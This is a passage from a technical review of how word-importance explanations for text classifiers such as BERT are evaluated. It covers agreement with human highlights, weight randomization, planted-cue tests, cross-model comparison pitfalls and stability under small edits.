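Pham and colleagues compared leave-one-out and input marginalization with human highlights on four sets of annotations, measuring overlap, precision, recall and the F1 score. Leave-one-out was closer to the annotators in 15 of the 16 comparisons. The exception was precision on film reviews, where it scored 0.476 against 0.513 for input marginalization. The gap was widest on the long passages of MultiRC, where leave-one-out found 29% of the highlighted tokens and input marginalization found 6%. LIME did better than both on film reviews, with an F1 score of 0.568 against 0.534 for leave-one-out.

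These scores come from deleting words and comparing log-odds. Using mask tokens and logits, Chiang and Lee found that leave-one-out scores matched human judgments less closely than gradient scores did.

The human highlights used for comparison are also unstable. When Chiang and Lee asked annotators to mark words whose removal would lower their confidence in the sentiment, they marked 21% of the words in a review. When the instructions included examples of complete phrases, they marked 45%. On one task, about 17% of people who passed only a loose quality check submitted no highlights, although the instructions said that empty answers would be rejected.

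Even careful annotators may mark words that the classifier ignores. Bastings and colleagues cite findings that BERT classifiers trained on IMDB reviews largely ignore the text when it contains a rating such as "3 out of 10". A faithful method would then highlight the rating and score lower when compared with annotators who marked the adjectives. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a review of such methods, notes that methods that do well on tests of the model's behaviour still often miss the words that people mark.

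### Random weights

Word scores that describe a classifier should change when its weights are randomized. Pham and colleagues replaced the final classification layer with random weights in three SST-2 classifiers and three e-SNLI classifiers, then recomputed the scores. They considered more sign changes better. On SST-2, the sign of a word's score changed in 71.41% of cases for leave-one-out and 62.27% for input marginalization.

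The test is good at detecting methods whose scores don't depend on the classifier, as with input marginalization on words that BERT can guess. It is less useful for ranking two methods when both respond to the classifier. If the new scores were unrelated to the old ones, about half of the signs would change, and both percentages are well above that. In a two-class model, a random final layer probably either agrees or disagrees with the trained one on most words at once, so the average over three classifiers depends heavily on chance. Passing the test is also weak evidence that the scores are correct, since they can react to the weights and still be wrong.

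### Planted cues

Planting a cue is the only one of these tests in which the tester knows the right answer. Bastings and colleagues proceed as follows:

1. Choose a rule, such as "the token #1 means positive", using tokens that don't occur in the data.
2. Copy some real texts, insert the tokens and set the labels according to the rule. Add these copies to the original training data, which makes it 20% larger.
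3. Train one classifier on the mixed data and another on the original data.
4. Test both on texts that all contain the cue. The first should be almost perfect and the second should do no better than guessing, which shows that the cue alone decides the label.
5. Compute word scores for the first classifier and check whether the planted tokens come out on top.

There were three kinds of cue. In the simplest, one token decides the label. In the second, that token counts only if another special token is also present. In the third, the order of two tokens decides the label. The BERT classifiers trained on mixed data were at least 99.7% accurate on texts with a cue, compared with 50% for those trained on the original data.

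The table shows how many of the planted tokens each method ranked at the top, averaged over film-review sentences, full film reviews and comments labelled for toxicity.

| Method on BERT | One token | Token with context | Ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the gradient | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| LIME, replacing with [UNK] | 0.99 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| LIME, replacing with [MASK] | 0.97 | 0.65 | 0.72 |
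| Integrated Gradients, from [MASK] | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.60 |

LIME did well on single tokens but much worse on pairs, so testing only single tokens would have been misleading. [UNK] mostly worked better than [MASK] as the replacement symbol. Bastings and colleagues suggest that this is because fine-tuning never uses [MASK], while unknown words do occur and they also deliberately replaced some words with [UNK] during training. That advantage probably wouldn't carry over to classifiers without such training.

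The size of the gradient is nearly perfect at finding the planted token here, but it did poorly in Madsen and colleagues' masking test on SST-2. These results are compatible because finding a planted token only requires locating the evidence, while lowering the probability of a class also requires telling apart the words that support it and the words that oppose it. The size of a gradient can't make that distinction because it has no sign.

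Bastings and colleagues didn't test leave-one-out. It should do well on all three kinds of cue, because removing any planted token breaks the rule, but the surrounding text may cause difficulty. If the cue and the review both point to "positive", the classifier can still predict "positive" from the review once the cue is gone, and the cue's score will be small. Bastings and colleagues also ran a version in which the cue always contradicts the original label, which would suit leave-one-out better. The methods they did test gave very similar results in that version. None of their cues is redundant, so a method could pass the test without being able to handle redundant words such as "superb" and "brilliant". Planting the same cue twice in one text would test this.

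Madsen and colleagues object more broadly that a method's success on a classifier with planted cues doesn't guarantee success on the classifier someone wants to explain. Bastings and colleagues' own results support this. One method that found single tokens perfectly in a recurrent network found only 29% to 59% of them in BERT.

### Comparing one classifier with another

People also use these tests to decide which of two classifiers is easier to explain, but the scores can mislead even if every explanation is correct. *Normalized AOPC* (Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with two models that each add up four features. One has weights of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and the other has 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 and 0. Both outputs start at 1. Removing features in the order of their true weights lowers the first model's output by 0.4, 0.7, 0.9 and 1.0, so the average fall is 0.75. The second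 model's average fall is 0.90, which is a better score only because the model relies on fewer features.

Interactions between features also affect the result. Another of their toy models adds 0.7 if at least one of two features is present and 0.3 if at least one of two others is. Removing any single feature changes nothing, so every leave-one-out score is 0, and the removal order depends on how the software breaks ties. The average fall can then be anywhere from 0.325 (worst) to 0.6 (best). If the model instead requires both features of a pair, the leave-one-out scores are 0.7, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.3. These are the exact effects of removing each feature alone, but removing the features in that order gives an average fall of 0.85, while first removing one feature from each pair gives 0.925.

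Edin and colleagues found the same problem in real classifiers by trying every possible order on short restaurant reviews. The highest average fall that any ranking could reach was about 0.3 for a RoBERTa model trained on film reviews and about 0.8 for a BERT model trained on restaurant reviews. A score of 0.25 would be excellent for the RoBERTa model and poor for the BERT model. Their correction rescales the score for each text:

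(score − lowest possible) / (highest possible − lowest possible).

For longer texts, a beam search estimates the two limits. With a beam size of five, this took about one minute for a text of 100 tokens and ten minutes for one of 512. News articles needed a beam size of 1,000, perhaps because several words have to be removed together before the prediction changes.

The correction often reordered the classifiers but hardly changed which explanation method did best on each. The rank correlation between raw and corrected scores was 0.81 to 0.99 for methods, and as low as 0.25 for classifiers. So raw scores are probably fine for choosing between masking and gradients on one classifier, but unsafe for choosing between classifiers. Edin and colleagues list Hase and colleagues' paper among eleven studies whose comparisons between models may need rechecking. Rechecking could change the estimate of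 how much of the difference between ordinary and specially trained classifiers comes from unfamiliar inputs.

Crothers, Viktor and Japkowicz (2023), in *Robust Infidelity*, show that comparing faithfulness scores between models can be badly misleading. They replaced tokens with [UNK], starting with the most important according to Integrated Gradients, until the prediction changed. On Wikipedia comments labelled for toxicity, BERT and RoBERTa performed almost equally well, with F1 scores of 90.3 and 90.7. But RoBERTa's prediction stayed the same on 86% of the comments even after every token was replaced, compared with only 9% for BERT. BERT therefore had a much higher faithfulness score, 30.4 against 11.8.

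BERT's higher score is not a strength, because about 91% of the comments in that dataset are harmless, and removing words from a harmless comment shouldn't make it toxic. If the tested sample had a similar mix, BERT must have called a large share of the harmless comments toxic once enough of their words had been replaced with [UNK]. RoBERTa behaved as a filter should. Crothers and colleagues conclude that masking tests can compare explanations of one model but not the interpretability of two models.

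*Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) warns of a related problem in generative models, where these tests may penalise methods unfairly when the methods remove different amounts of information. It adjusts the scores for the loss one would expect. For encoders, Edin and colleagues and Crothers and colleagues tested models from 2018 and 2019, so it is unclear how much ModernBERT classifiers differ from one another.

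### Stability under small edits

Explanations can also change when a typo is corrected. Zhang and colleagues report that auditors of HR and compliance software raised this problem after a correction changed the stated reason for a risk flag.

They measured this with leave-one-out on two encoders and four generative models, using 200 texts from each of three datasets. They edited every text in 18 ways, by swapping or deleting characters, replacing, deleting or shuffling words, or translating the text into German and back. Most edits changed 5%, 10% or 20% of the characters or words. They counted how often the top-ranked word changed.

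| Model | Top word changed | Top word changed, same prediction | Overlap of the top five words |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 47.5% | 47.1% | 0.62 |
| RoBERTa | 46.5% | 46.5% | 0.60 |
| Qwen 7B | 14.7% | 12.5% | 0.85 |
| Llama 8B | 15.0% | 13.3% | 0.85 |
| Qwen 14B | 11.9% | 10.5% | 0.87 |
| Llama 70B | 8.3% | 7.5% | 0.89 |

For the encoders, the top word changed in almost half of the cases even when the prediction stayed the same. The rate was highest on long texts, at 59% for BERT on full film reviews compared with 41% on single sentences. On a smaller set of BERT examples, LIME's top word changed in 74% of cases, compared with 59% for leave-one-out.

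The averages combine edits with very different effects. Deleting words changed the encoders' top word in 83% of cases and shuffling them in 69%, but synonyms and back-translation did so in only about 3%. Some of the changes from deletion were unavoidable. Zhang and colleagues deleted about 12% of the words on average, so the former top word was itself deleted in roughly that share of cases.

The way Zhang and colleagues define the "top word" may explain more, because their formula treats it as a position in the text. If their code follows the formula, deleting an early word shifts every later word and counts as a change even if the same word stays on top. They also break ties in favour of the leftmost word, so a generative model whose probability stays at 1.000 whichever word is missing would always have the first word on top and look perfectly stable. This explanation is only a possibility,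 and it doesn't account for why back-translation, which can rewrite the whole text, changed so little. Comparing the words themselves rather than their positions, and reporting how often scores tie, would settle the question.

The encoders' predictions are also surprisingly steady. RoBERTa kept its label in every case, even when a fifth of the words were missing or out of order. By contrast, Pham and colleagues found that deleting a single token lowered a BERT classifier's accuracy on short texts by several points. An encoder that gives nearly every text the same label would be just as steady, but its word scores would be close to noise.

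Zhang and colleagues recommend larger generative models where auditors need consistent explanations. But these models have 7 to 70 billion parameters, compared with 110 to 125 million for the encoders, and they answer a prompt instead of using a classification layer. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the effects of architecture and size, and that a stable model can still be consistently misleading. Their scores also come from deleting words and comparing probabilities, so the percentages don't carry over directly to mask tokens and logits. Masking keeps the remaining words in their positions, which may make the scores steadier, and log-odds avoid the ties that rounded probabilities produce.

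A change in the top-ranked word doesn't always mean the score is faulty. If "superb" scores 1.90 and "brilliant" scores 1.85, a trivial edit can swap them, although the explanation has hardly changed. A more useful check for a masked classifier would be to make a few harmless edits, such as typos and synonyms, and record how much each word's log-odds score varies. If the gap between two words is smaller than this variation, it is too small to rank them.
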